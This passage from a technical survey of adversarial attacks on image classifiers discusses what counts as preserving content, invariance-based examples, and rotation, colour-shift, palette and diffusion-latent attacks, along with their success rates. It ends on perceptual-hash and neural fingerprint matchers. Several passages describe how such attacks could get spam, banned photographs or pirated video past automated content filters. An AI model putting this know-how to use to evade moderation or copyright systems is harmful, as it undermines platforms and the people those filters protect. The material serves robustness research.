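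| A photograph with a lurid purple tint | counts only if it still looks realistic | counts | doesn't count: people notice the change |
| A photograph with a subtle change of colour | counts | counts | counts |
| A photograph with a different bird blended in seamlessly | counts | counts | counts |

The third condition from Fazlija and colleagues adds naturalness, as the purple bird example shows. Naturalness matters to an attacker who has to get past a guard, but not to one who only has to preserve content, such as the person pirating the boxing match.

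The replaced bird satisfies all three definitions because the category is the only content they require an attack to preserve. The SCOOTER definition is therefore too lax about identity for the person posting a compromising photograph, and it is also too strict about appearance. A paper can report a high success rate for "unrestricted" attacks without testing whether any particular content survived.

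### Large changes that keep the content

Pixel distance is a convenient but unreliable substitute for all these judgements, because a small change can alter an image's content and a large change can preserve it. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated one of these problems on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits. The leading defence for MNIST in 2018 was an adversarially trained classifier by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken with $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3.

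Gilmer and colleagues ignored the size of the change and protected the digit instead. They defined the foreground as every pixel within a Manhattan distance of 2, meaning two horizontal or vertical steps, of a pixel brighter than 0.7:

$$F(x) = \{\, p \;:\; \|p - q\|_1 \le 2 \text{ for some pixel } q \text{ with } x_q > 0.7 \,\}.$$

The attack left the strokes of the digit and a narrow margin around them unchanged. Everything else counted as background, which the attack could change freely. The defence had 0% robustness to this attack.

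Training on a larger ball wouldn't have solved the problem. The altered images were so far from the originals in every $\ell_p$ norm that a ball large enough to include them would also have included images of other digits.

A cruder attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the classifier still got it right. It needed no knowledge of the classifier or its training data and took a median of 6 queries. If every line were equally likely to work, each would have roughly a one in nine chance.

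Gilmer and colleagues found the result unsurprising, since the defence was designed for attacks under different rules. Their own rule depends on MNIST's bright strokes and dark backgrounds. For a photograph, they suggest that an attacker could mark the background by hand. The rule guarantees only that the original digit is still there, so it would allow an attacker to write a second digit in the margin.

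People can also recognize heavily altered photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) laid geometric patterns over pictures from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At the highest opacity used in its comparison with people, even the best classifiers misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people identified correctly.

### Small changes that alter the content

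An image's content can also change while the distance stays small. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is invisible. A classifier's label should change with the pineapple but not with the noise, so no single radius is right for both.

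Tramèr and colleagues call the usual kind of attack image a sensitivity-based adversarial example, because the classifier reacts to a change that it should ignore. An invariance-based adversarial example is the reverse. It starts from a correctly classified image $x$, and the altered image $x^*$ satisfies

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq \bot, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon.$$

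The symbol $\bot$ stands for images that people can't label, so $x^*$ must clearly show something else. The distance limit rules out the trivial attack of using an unrelated picture of an 8 that the classifier happens to classify as a 3.

Changing an image's content while keeping the classifier's answer the same doesn't help an attacker who must preserve the starting image. But it could suit a content-constrained attacker, who could turn a picture that a filter has correctly passed as harmless into a forbidden one that the filter still passes.

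A defence can make this worse by keeping the classifier's answer constant over too large a radius around an image $x$. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that alters the true label of $x$. If the radius is smaller than $\epsilon^*(x)$, large but harmless changes, such as a shifted background, can still fool the classifier. If the radius is larger, the ball contains an image with a different true label, and a classifier that labels $x$ correctly must mislabel that image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already made a related point about linear classifiers, which multiply the image by a matrix. The matrix's largest singular value limits how much it can amplify a change. Its smallest singular value and its null space, the set of changes that it maps to zero, determine which changes have little or no effect on the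 output. These quantities can vary separately, so making a classifier less sensitive to small changes doesn't stop it from missing changes in content.

To find invariance-based examples, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST digit and searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations to line the two up. They then changed the original's pixels towards that image's, within the perturbation limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits, and an example succeeded if at least 70% of them gave it the same new label.

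The automated attack succeeded on 21% of images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. The handmade images succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4. An attack that could change a few pixels by any amount succeeded on 55% of images, altering about 26 pixels on average when it worked.

Some of the automatically generated images at budget 0.3 changed the label people gave. An undefended classifier's output matched the new human label on 33% of these images, while the output of a classifier adversarially trained at that budget matched it on none.

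The makers of one defence proved that, for at least 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the classifier's answer. On the 100 automated images made within that limit, the classifier's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but changes of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter an image enough that its original label is no longer right.

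Ordinary testing doesn't expose the problem because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and digits halfway between a 3 and a 5 hardly occur in the training or test set. A classifier can therefore do well with cues that don't define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the adversarial training, the classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained for large budgets still did worse than an undefended classifier.

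#### Does this happen beyond handwritten digits?

MNIST was the only dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness by 2020, and a budget of 0.4 is more than twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images, which shows that the problem also occurs at ordinary budgets.

The three people who judged these pictures also labelled the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images, and each person's fell by at least 21%. The attack therefore caused much of their difficulty, though the pictures may also have been hard to begin with, since they come from the quarter of the test set on which the classifier failed.

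People can be misled more thoroughly on larger photographs. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained classifiers to guide changes with an $\ell_2$ size of up to 30. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers differed from the original category. When the changes targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size guided by an ordinary classifier had very little effect. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

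However, a budget of 30 is large. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the most distant image in the standard ImageNet $\ell_\infty$ ball is only about 6 from the original in $\ell_2$ distance. The experiment shows that small changes can alter what people see if the attacker chooses the right direction, but it doesn't show that the standard ball contains many images altered in this way.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports two images, altered within the 8/255 budget, that a lecture audience misidentified in the same way as the classifier. The audience mostly called an altered house a road, and took an altered sea for a mountain. The test was informal, with two pictures and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't show how common such images are.

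#### A classifier's answer is a poor guide

Adversarial training does not ensure that a classifier divides up images as people do, so a robust classifier can't be assumed to be a good judge of whether content has survived. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 generated pictures, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Sixty people chose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

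The two classifiers' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because they always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them matched any given person. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time, so robust classifiers' judgements partly overlap with people's, but not enough to replace them.

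A classifier can also give an image the same label long after the content has disappeared. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) replaced the norm ball's maximum distance with a *minimum* distance and searched for images that kept their original label. At an $\ell_2$ distance of 16 on CIFAR-10, the attacked classifier still labelled every image correctly, with almost complete confidence, while a separately trained classifier labelled 48.5% correctly. The second classifier is only a rough stand-in for a person, and Borji's human check had only five participants. Still, the images dissolve into coloured noise as the distance grows, and the attacked classifier's confidence doesn't drop.

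#### Would a better distance help?

Tramèr and colleagues define an ideal distance as one under which every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had one could classify every image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example, so the classifier under attack would be unnecessary. The proof does not rule out imperfect measures that do better than pixel distance.

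### Pictures with no single answer

People often disagree about what a picture shows, and then whether its content counts as the same depends on the rule for combining their answers. Suppose ten people all call the original a cat. After the attack, four say cat, three say dog and three say fox. "Cat" is still the most common label, so the picture meets the content condition of Fazlija and colleagues, even though six of the ten no longer call it a cat. Brown and colleagues would reject it. Under the 70% rule of Tramèr and colleagues, it hasn't acquired a new label.

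The right threshold depends on what the attacker gains. A spammer still reaches some people if only four in ten can read the advertisement, but an attacker who has to convince one particular guard may get nothing from a picture that would convince four guards in ten.

Fazlija and colleagues exclude original images with more than one valid label for another reason. If a photograph could fairly be labeled either a desk or a computer, an attacker could switch the classifier from one label to the other and claim success, even though both labels are correct.

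Pictures with several objects raise the same difficulty. Brown and colleagues exclude pictures of a bird perched on a bicycle, which keeps the scoring unambiguous, but real attackers face no such restriction. A spammer can put a large holiday photograph above a small advertisement. A classifier that must choose one label may defensibly choose "beach", and the advertisement then gets through.

For a filter, it makes more sense to let the oracle return the set $C(x)$ of everything the picture contains. The filter fails when the payload $P$ is in $C(x)$ and the filter doesn't report it, whatever else it reports. This definition also covers an MNIST image with a second digit added in the margin, since the original digit is still in $C(x)$.

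Even this assumes that people can list what a picture contains. Gaziv and colleagues tried, with some success, to split viewers' answers between two animals by blending features of both into one picture. No part of such a picture clearly belongs to one animal, so a list of its contents would again depend on a vote.

### Why "looks the same" is not transitive

An attacker can also change a picture gradually. Fort found an accidental example in the code for an attack on one of his defences. The code worked in rounds and limited each round's change to 8/255, but it measured the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to hide the picture in noise. The attack's first author confirmed the error.

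Although every round obeyed the limit, the combined result exceeded it. Human judgement has the same weakness. We can turn a photograph of a cat into one of a ship in at most 255 steps by changing each pixel value by no more than 1/255 per step. Hardly anybody could tell consecutive pictures apart. If "looks the same" were transitive, the cat would therefore look the same as the ship. It doesn't, so the relation isn't transitive.

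"Has the same majority label" *is* transitive, because it compares descriptions. But the series begins with "cat" and ends with another label, so the majority label must change between two neighbouring pictures that nobody can tell apart. The change needn't reflect a sudden difference in what people see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, people's accuracy declined gradually as the pattern over the photographs became more opaque. A majority vote turns a gradual decline like this into a sharp boundary, perhaps where the share of people answering "cat" falls from 51% to 49%.

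The same reasoning limits the norm-ball assumption that every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ has the same true label as $x$. With a budget of 8/255, 32 steps are enough to turn any image into any other. If the assumption held around every image, all images would have the same label. It can hold only around images far enough from a border between true labels, as most ordinary test photographs presumably are.

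A moderator therefore can't rely on comparing each new edit of a banned photograph with the previous edit, and has to compare it with the original or judge separately whether each picture shows Ana.

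## Changing an image while keeping its content

An attacker who must keep a picture's content may submit any image in $A_{\text{pres}}(x)$, but a program can't search that set, because deciding what belongs to it takes a person. Researchers search a stand-in instead. They pick a transformation $T$ with adjustable settings $\theta$, fix a range $\Theta$ for the settings, and let the attacker submit anything in

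$$S(x) = \{\, T(x;\theta) \;:\; \theta \in \Theta \,\}.$$

For example, $T$ might rotate the photograph by an angle $\theta$. The researchers argue before the search that $T$ preserves the content, so that $S(x)$ lies inside $A_{\text{pres}}(x)$. They then copy the original's label to every result, as they would in a norm ball, and nobody inspects the images during the search.

If some settings of the transformation don't preserve the content, the search may well find them, since removing the cat from an image is an effective way to stop a classifier from outputting "cat". $S(x)$ also leaves out most of the images that keep the content, so a classifier that correctly classifies every rotated version of an image may still misclassify a purple-tinted one. A more flexible transformation covers more of the content-preserving set, but it is harder to argue that all its results keep the content.

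### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker turn a picture by up to 30 degrees and slide it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

$$u' = u\cos\varphi - v\sin\varphi + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\varphi + v\cos\varphi + \delta v.$$

The settings are three numbers, the angle $\varphi$ and the two shifts, so the attacker can try nearly every combination. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which gives 775 versions of each picture. The attack succeeds if the classifier gets any of them wrong. The researchers compared this grid search with picking the worst of ten random settings and with running 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three numbers. The table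 gives the accuracy of undefended networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 grid settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random draw. Mądry and colleagues found gradient searches much more reliable in a norm ball. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they saw many separate peaks, a lot of them low, where a gradient search can get stuck. On MNIST, the loss also has large flat areas where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that fool a classifier don't form one continuous range. With only three settings to search, though, the attacker doesn't need gradients.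 Random and grid searches also work on a black-box system, since they use only the classifier's outputs.

People can recognise a dog in a photograph tilted by 30 degrees, so tilting is said to preserve content. But it also pushes the corners out of the frame and leaves black wedges in their place. To test whether this lost content explained the errors, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame. The accuracy of networks trained on such images still fell to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

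Training against norm-ball attacks gave little protection. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained that way fell from 80.2% to 6.0% under the grid search. On MNIST, the network with the norm-ball defence did worse than the undefended one, with 1.2% accuracy compared with 26.0%.

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) widens the set to six parameters, which also cover scaling and cropping, and caps their norm to keep the changes modest. This constraint is again a norm ball, but it limits the parameters instead of the pixels. Many of the freer methods below also limit their parameters this way.

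### One colour change for the whole picture

The simplest colour attack has only two settings. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). All three run from 0 to 1. The attack adds the same two shifts to every pixel:

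$$x'_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x'_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x'_V = x_V.$$

The "mod" takes a hue that passes 1 back round to 0, and "clip" cuts off saturations outside the permitted range.

The search tries up to 1,000 random recolourings of the image. On try $i$, counting from 0, it randomly draws $\delta_H$ between 0 and 1 and $\delta_S$ between $-i/1000$ and $i/1000$. It recolours the image with these values, runs the classifier on the result and stops at the first wrong label.

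Suppose the picture shows a red truck, and a typical pixel on it has red 0.8, green 0.2 and blue 0.2. Its hue is 0, its saturation 0.75 and its value 0.8. The first draw can only change the hue, and $\delta_H = 1/3$ turns the pixel green (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). If the classifier still labels the image "truck", the program draws again. By $i = 200$ the saturation may change by up to 0.2. Drawing $\delta_H = 0.6$ and $\delta_S = -0.15$ turns the original red pixel a duller blue, roughly (0.32, 0.51, 0.8). The hue and saturation of the sky and the road shift by the same amounts. The range for saturation widens slowly because large changes in saturation make a picture grey or garish, and Hosseini and Poovendran wanted to find small changes first.

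The first random colour shift fooled VGG16, an ordinary network, on more than 14% of CIFAR-10 images. With up to 1,000 tries per image, the attack reduced VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training VGG16 on colour-shifted images raised its accuracy under attack to 69.1%, but Hosseini and Poovendran expected it to remain vulnerable to other content-preserving changes.

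An attack that adjusts only two settings has limited control over which wrong label the classifier gives. The targeted version succeeded 35.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) reports a success rate of only 1.2% on ImageNet, which has a thousand labels.

Hosseini and Poovendran argue that an image's content survives a colour change because people have a "shape bias": they name objects by shape more than by colour. This argument works well for CIFAR-10's ships and trucks, but less well where colour helps define the object. For example, a goldfinch shifted from yellow to blue might pass for an indigo bunting, which has a separate label in ImageNet.

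#### Any function of colour

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, allow far more than two shifts. The attacker chooses a function $\psi$ that turns each colour into another colour, and applies it to every pixel:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\to\; (\psi(x_1), \dots, \psi(x_n)).$$

The program stores the new colour for each point on a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 colours and interpolates between them. That makes 46,875 adjustable numbers, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values. Many of the grid colours don't occur in a given picture, but requiring a single function still does little by itself to limit changes to an image this small. Two further rules restrict the attack. No colour may move by more than 0.1 in red, green or blue, about three times the usual norm-ball budget, and a penalty in the loss discourages moving similar colours in different directions. Laidlaw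 and Feizi search with projected gradient descent, as in norm-ball attacks.

Pixels that had the same colour before the attack have the same colour after it, so a plain red door can't become speckled. Outlines generally survive too, but this isn't strictly guaranteed. Two shades less than 0.2 apart could move to the same colour and erase a faint edge, and only the penalty discourages this. The attack can't repaint a red car without also changing a red coat beside it. The limit of 0.1 also prevents it from turning a red truck blue, which the hue shift does easily.

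Laidlaw and Feizi's colour changes cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9%, and to 3.0% when they measured colours in CIELUV, a system in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. Accuracy fell less, from 84.4% to 59.2%, for a classifier defended with TRADES, a training method designed for perturbations within a norm ball. The hue shift left a different defended network with 8.4% accuracy. Defences built for small pixel changes therefore seem to offer some protection against modest colour changes but almost none against large ones.

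Converting every image to greyscale before classification didn't help. The accuracy of a network trained on greyscale images still fell from 88.3% to 4.1%, because $\psi$ can change a colour's brightness as well as its hue.

Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that combining a colour function with small pixel noise can produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, suppose an attacker may darken the whole picture by up to 10% and then change any pixel by up to 0.03. Two grey pixels at 0.80 can both be darkened to 0.72, and noise can then raise the first to 0.75. Noise alone can't produce this result because the second pixel moved by more than 0.03, and darkening alone can't because it keeps equal pixels equal. When Laidlaw and Feizi combined the colour function, ordinary $\ell_\infty$ noise and a smooth warp that moves each pixel slightly, the TRADES classifier's accuracy fell to 5.7%.

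### Recolouring with knowledge of the scene

A single colour function can turn skin green as easily as an umbrella. To avoid unnatural results such as green skin, several attacks use a second neural network that has learned something about what scenes contain.

*ColorFool* (2019) requires objects to keep their apparent shape and arrangement, and colours to look natural. It divides an image into regions and restricts colour changes in sky, water, plants and people, where viewers notice such changes most. It recolours the other regions at random until the classifier makes a mistake. In *Natural Color Fool* (2022), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues object that the list of sensitive regions is based on the designers' intuition, which varies from person to person.

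Bhattad and colleagues get plausible colours from a network trained to colour greyscale photographs. The network takes as input the lightness of each pixel and a few "hints", which are points where the correct colour is supplied. The attack keeps the lightness and the network fixed, and uses gradients to change the hints' colours and positions until the classifier returns a chosen wrong label. To keep things like roads their usual colour, they first sort the image's colours into eight groups and measure how confident the colouring network is about each. They then copy 50 hints from the original image, all from the four groups with the highest confidence. The attack can change the colours of things like umbrellas more freely, because umbrellas come in any colour and the network is less confident about them.

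An earlier version altered the colouring network itself and had no such constraint. In one picture it turned the grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the picture a tench (a fish), although a car was still plainly visible.

Keeping the lightness fixed gives a stronger assurance that content is preserved than most methods here offer, since everything visible in a black-and-white print of the original is still visible in the result. The attack should also have little effect on a classifier that ignores colour, and a test by Yuan and colleagues supports this. When images were converted to greyscale first, the classifier misclassified 27.8% of the recoloured images, compared with 26.7% of unaltered ones.

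The attack by Bhattad and colleagues, which used full knowledge of the network, made an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet produce the chosen wrong label 99.8% of the time. The same images worked on two other networks 28.6% and 31.0% of the time. Bhattad and colleagues also attacked an image-captioning system and could change a single word of the caption without changing the rest.

Their second attack takes texture from an image of the target class and adds it to the original image. Its objective has no term for preserving the original content. The main safeguard is to stop after a few steps, because the picture otherwise starts to look like a painting. The attack reached 98.0% targeted success on ResNet-50.

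#### Borrowing palettes from real photographs

Yuan and colleagues built a library of 20 palettes for each of 150 kinds of region, such as cars or mountains, from a collection of labelled scenes. Given a photograph, their attack runs as follows:

1. A segmentation network labels the regions.
2. The program picks a random palette for each kind of region and mixes them, in proportion to area, into one target palette.
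3. It computes a 3 × 3 matrix $M$ that makes the spread of the photograph's colours match the target, and recolours every pixel:

$$x'_i = M(x_i - \mu) + \mu',$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average colours of the photograph and of the target palette.

4. It tries 50 such mixtures on a substitute classifier and keeps the most damaging one.
5. It adjusts $M$ with 15 gradient steps, changing no entry by more than 0.2.

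The program repeats the last two steps ten times and submits the best result.

The attack applies the same matrix to every pixel, so it can't change the car and the sky differently where they share a colour, even though effort goes into telling them apart. In effect, it is a colour function in Laidlaw and Feizi's sense, defined by only twelve numbers and with no fixed limit on how far a colour may move.

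That missing limit seems to explain its results. Yuan and colleagues wanted images that fool classifiers the attacker has never seen. Images made against ResNet-18 fooled VGG-19 72.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% for hue and saturation shifts and 39.9% for Laidlaw and Feizi's attack. These rates include the errors VGG-19 makes without any attack, which occur on 11.4% of unaltered images. When Yuan and colleagues made images against another network and tested them on ResNet-18, the success rate was 57.7% with the full library and 24.6% with only the small adjustments to $M$. ResNet-18 misclassifies 16.1% of unaltered images, so the adjustments alone add little.

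The palettes come from real scenes, so the colours are plausible, but they can still be wrong for an object whose identity depends on its colour, such as the goldfinch. The search is also limited to 20 palettes for each kind of region, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Changing one named attribute

Some generative networks take a face and a list of attributes, such as "eyeglasses", and return the face with those attributes changed. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses one called a Fader Network. The attack computes how the classifier's loss depends on the attribute setting and changes only that setting. In one example, the network adds eyeglasses to a woman's face, and a gender classifier then labels her a man.

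When an attack edits labelled attributes, the attacker can state exactly what may change, which makes the argument that the content is preserved easy to follow. For example, adding glasses doesn't change who somebody is. But the argument holds only if the generator has learned to separate glasses from everything else, and it fails if adding glasses also reshapes the nose. Changing the attribute must also leave the correct label unchanged, so an attack on a gender classifier can't freely change gender. The search is also limited to changes the attributes describe, so a network trained on faces with labelled glasses can't be used for photographs of trucks.

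### Moving an image's latent code

A generative model turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. An attacker who finds the code that produces a given photograph can change the code slightly and generate a new picture. This can change colour, texture and shape together, without the attacker having to specify them in advance.

Early versions used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. One method, Latent-HSJA, needs only the classifier's final label. According to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), it finds a targeted example in under 20,000 queries, while an earlier approach took hundreds of thousands. The paper also lists Latent-HSJA's weaknesses. The code has far fewer dimensions than the image, so the GAN can't generate most pictures.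 A GAN trained on faces can't handle other subjects. And the code recovered from a photograph regenerates it only approximately, so a picture of Ana may lose some of her likeness before the attack begins. The paper's own method at most doubles the number of dimensions available to the search, and it reduces the reconstruction error.

#### A diffusion model as the search space

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model trained on a wide range of pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The DDIM sampling method adds no randomness during these steps, so the same starting noise always yields the same picture. A program can then run the steps approximately in reverse, from a photograph $x$ to the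 noise $z$ that would regenerate it, called the latent code.

Small errors build up during the reversal. Chen and colleagues correct for them by adjusting one of the model's text inputs at every step until the regenerated sequence matches the original. A captioning model supplies the other text input, a description of the photograph. The reconstructions are good enough that classifiers' average error rate rises only from 6.8% on the originals to 7.4%.

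The attack then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the noise:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa} \; L\big(D(z+\delta),\, y\big) \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{MSE}\big(D(z+\delta),\, x\big).$$

$D$ is the 50 denoising steps that turn noise into a picture, and $L$ is the classifier's loss. The second term is the average squared difference between the new picture and the old one, which discourages large changes. The noise values have a standard deviation of about 1, so the budget $\kappa = 0.1$ lets each value change by up to about a tenth of a standard deviation.

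Computing the exact gradient through all 50 steps would take too much memory, so Chen and colleagues treat the whole chain as multiplication by a constant, about 14.6, and apply the gradient from the end of the chain directly to the noise. Since each update uses only the gradient's sign, the constant has no effect. The approximation is crude, but ten updates were enough. Decoding the altered noise gives the attack image. Producing one takes about two minutes on a fast graphics processor, compared with roughly ten seconds for Yuan and colleagues' palettes.

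#### Does a small latent move keep the meaning?

Chen and colleagues assume that if $\delta$ is extremely small, the picture stays consistent with the original. This is the norm-ball assumption applied to the code instead of the pixels. It is plausible because the model produces realistic pictures from most codes, and similar codes usually give similar pictures. The fixed caption also pulls the result towards the described scene, and the distance term pulls it towards the original pixels.

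None of this prevents the content from changing. A decoder can turn a small move in one direction into a large visible change, and the search looks for a direction that changes the classifier's output. The search must also stay among natural-looking images, which mostly excludes the random-looking noise that norm-ball attacks usually rely on. One of the easier ways to stop a good classifier from labeling an image as a strawberry may therefore be to make it look less like a strawberry. The generative model's training discourages ugly images but doesn't ensure that they show the right thing. Hosseini and Poovendran had already excluded an earlier GAN attack from their definition because its images look natural but may belong to a different class.

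Chen and colleagues report that their attack sometimes alters the main subject, and suggest that a poor caption may be the cause. A caption can also be too general. "A woman holding a card" fits any woman and any card, so only the distance term keeps the attack from changing Ana's face or the offer written on the card. But small lettering covers so few pixels that garbling it barely changes the average.

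#### What the success rates measure

Chen and colleagues ran most of the attacks in this section on the same 1,000 images. They made each attack image to fool ResNet-50 and then tested it on nine other networks. The percentages are the share of images the classifier got wrong.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Average of nine other networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 88.0% | 36.4% |
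| One function of colour | 96.4% | 23.7% |
| Colouring network with hints | 97.2% | 32.0% |
| Texture from another image | 99.0% | 26.0% |
| Random recolouring by region (*ColorFool*) | 90.1% | 17.2% |
| Palettes from real scenes | 91.4% | 41.9% |
| Latent code of a diffusion model | 88.3% | 59.5% |

Every method does well against the network it was made for, but the methods differ in how well their images fool other networks. By that measure, the crude hue shift from 2018 beats three of the four later colour attacks, and the latent attack is clearly the best. It fooled each of the nine networks on between 52% and 69% of the images, including networks with designs very unlike ResNet-50. On some of those, the palette attacks succeeded on only about 20% of the images.

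Chen and colleagues attribute this to the space of natural images, which they say determines how well the attack transfers, whatever the classifier's design. Another possible explanation is that some of the pictures no longer show the labelled object. Any accurate classifier would then disagree with the old label, and the attack would appear to transfer to all of them about equally. Success rates can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because they count any disagreement with the original label as a success. People need to judge what the images show, and Fazlija and colleagues have since shown people images from this attack and from several colour attacks.

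#### Later latent attacks

Later work has mostly tried to preserve the content better. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) says that existing latent attacks often fail to preserve the original's content because small changes to the latent code have large effects. It treats resemblance to the original and success against the classifier as conflicting goals, and handles them in two stages instead of balancing them in a single formula.

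*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) changes the code late in the cleaning process, when little noise remains. By then the layout and main objects are largely fixed, so a change mostly affects detail and can't alter shapes much. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, writes the description that guides the result.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats latent-code attacks as one of four families of diffusion attacks on image classifiers. It describes another safeguard, in which the DiffAttack method uses the diffusion model's internal attention maps. Self-attention records how the parts of a picture relate to one another, and DiffAttack penalises changes to it to preserve the picture's structure. Cross-attention links the words of the description to parts of the picture, and the attack deliberately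 disrupts those links. A picture could keep its structure under this penalty and still show a different person, since two faces in the same pose have much the same layout.

*ScoreAdv* (2025) adjusts the picture at every cleaning step instead of searching for one altered code. After the diffusion model removes some noise, ScoreAdv uses the classifier's gradient to nudge the picture towards the chosen wrong label. It can do this without an original image. When the attacker needs content from a particular photograph, ScoreAdv uses a saliency map to mark which parts to carry over. The map comes from ScoreCAM, which finds the regions a classifier's output depends on. If a classifier labels a photograph of Ana "trainers", those regions might be her shoes.

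## When one particular picture or person must stay recognisable

A classifier with a "truck" label should still recognise a recoloured truck as a truck, whichever truck it is. Copyright filters and face recognisers have to identify a particular picture or person. A studio wants to find copies of its own film, and a gate that admits Ana has to keep out every other woman. The content $K(x)$ is then the identity of that picture or person. A fixed list of general labels can't capture this, so these systems compare the submitted image with stored records of known pictures or people.

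### What a matcher compares

A copyright matcher can't search for identical files, because saving a picture again changes its bytes. Instead it computes a fingerprint $h(x)$, a short description of the picture, and compares it with the fingerprints of $N$ registered images $r_1, \dots, r_N$. It reports a match when

$$\min_{j}\; d\big(h(x),\, h(r_j)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $d$ is a distance between fingerprints and $\tau$ is a threshold. An attacker who starts from a registered image $r$ needs some $x' \in A_{\text{pres}}(r)$ whose fingerprint is further than $\tau$ from every entry.

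The older kind of fingerprint is a perceptual hash, a string of bits that should change little when somebody compresses or resizes the picture. To compute pHash, a common example, a program shrinks the picture to a small greyscale square and splits it into wave patterns, from broad changes of brightness to fine detail. It keeps only the broad patterns and writes a 1 for each one stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. The distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ.

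The perceptual hashes of unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, as random strings would. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) checked this on the Flickr 1 Million collection. The pHashes of unrelated photographs differed in 49% of their bits on average, and those of a photograph and its rescaled copy in 0.2%. But one rescaled copy differed from its original in 47% of the bits, and one pair of unrelated photographs differed in only 12.5%, so no threshold sorts every pair correctly, even when the only edit is a change of size.

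Newer matchers use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers. SSCD was trained specifically to give edited copies of a picture similar lists. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image network whose output can also be used for matching.

### Why cropping moves the fingerprint

The fingerprint describes the whole frame, but viewers of a pirated boxing match put up with cropping because the fight they care about fills only part of it.

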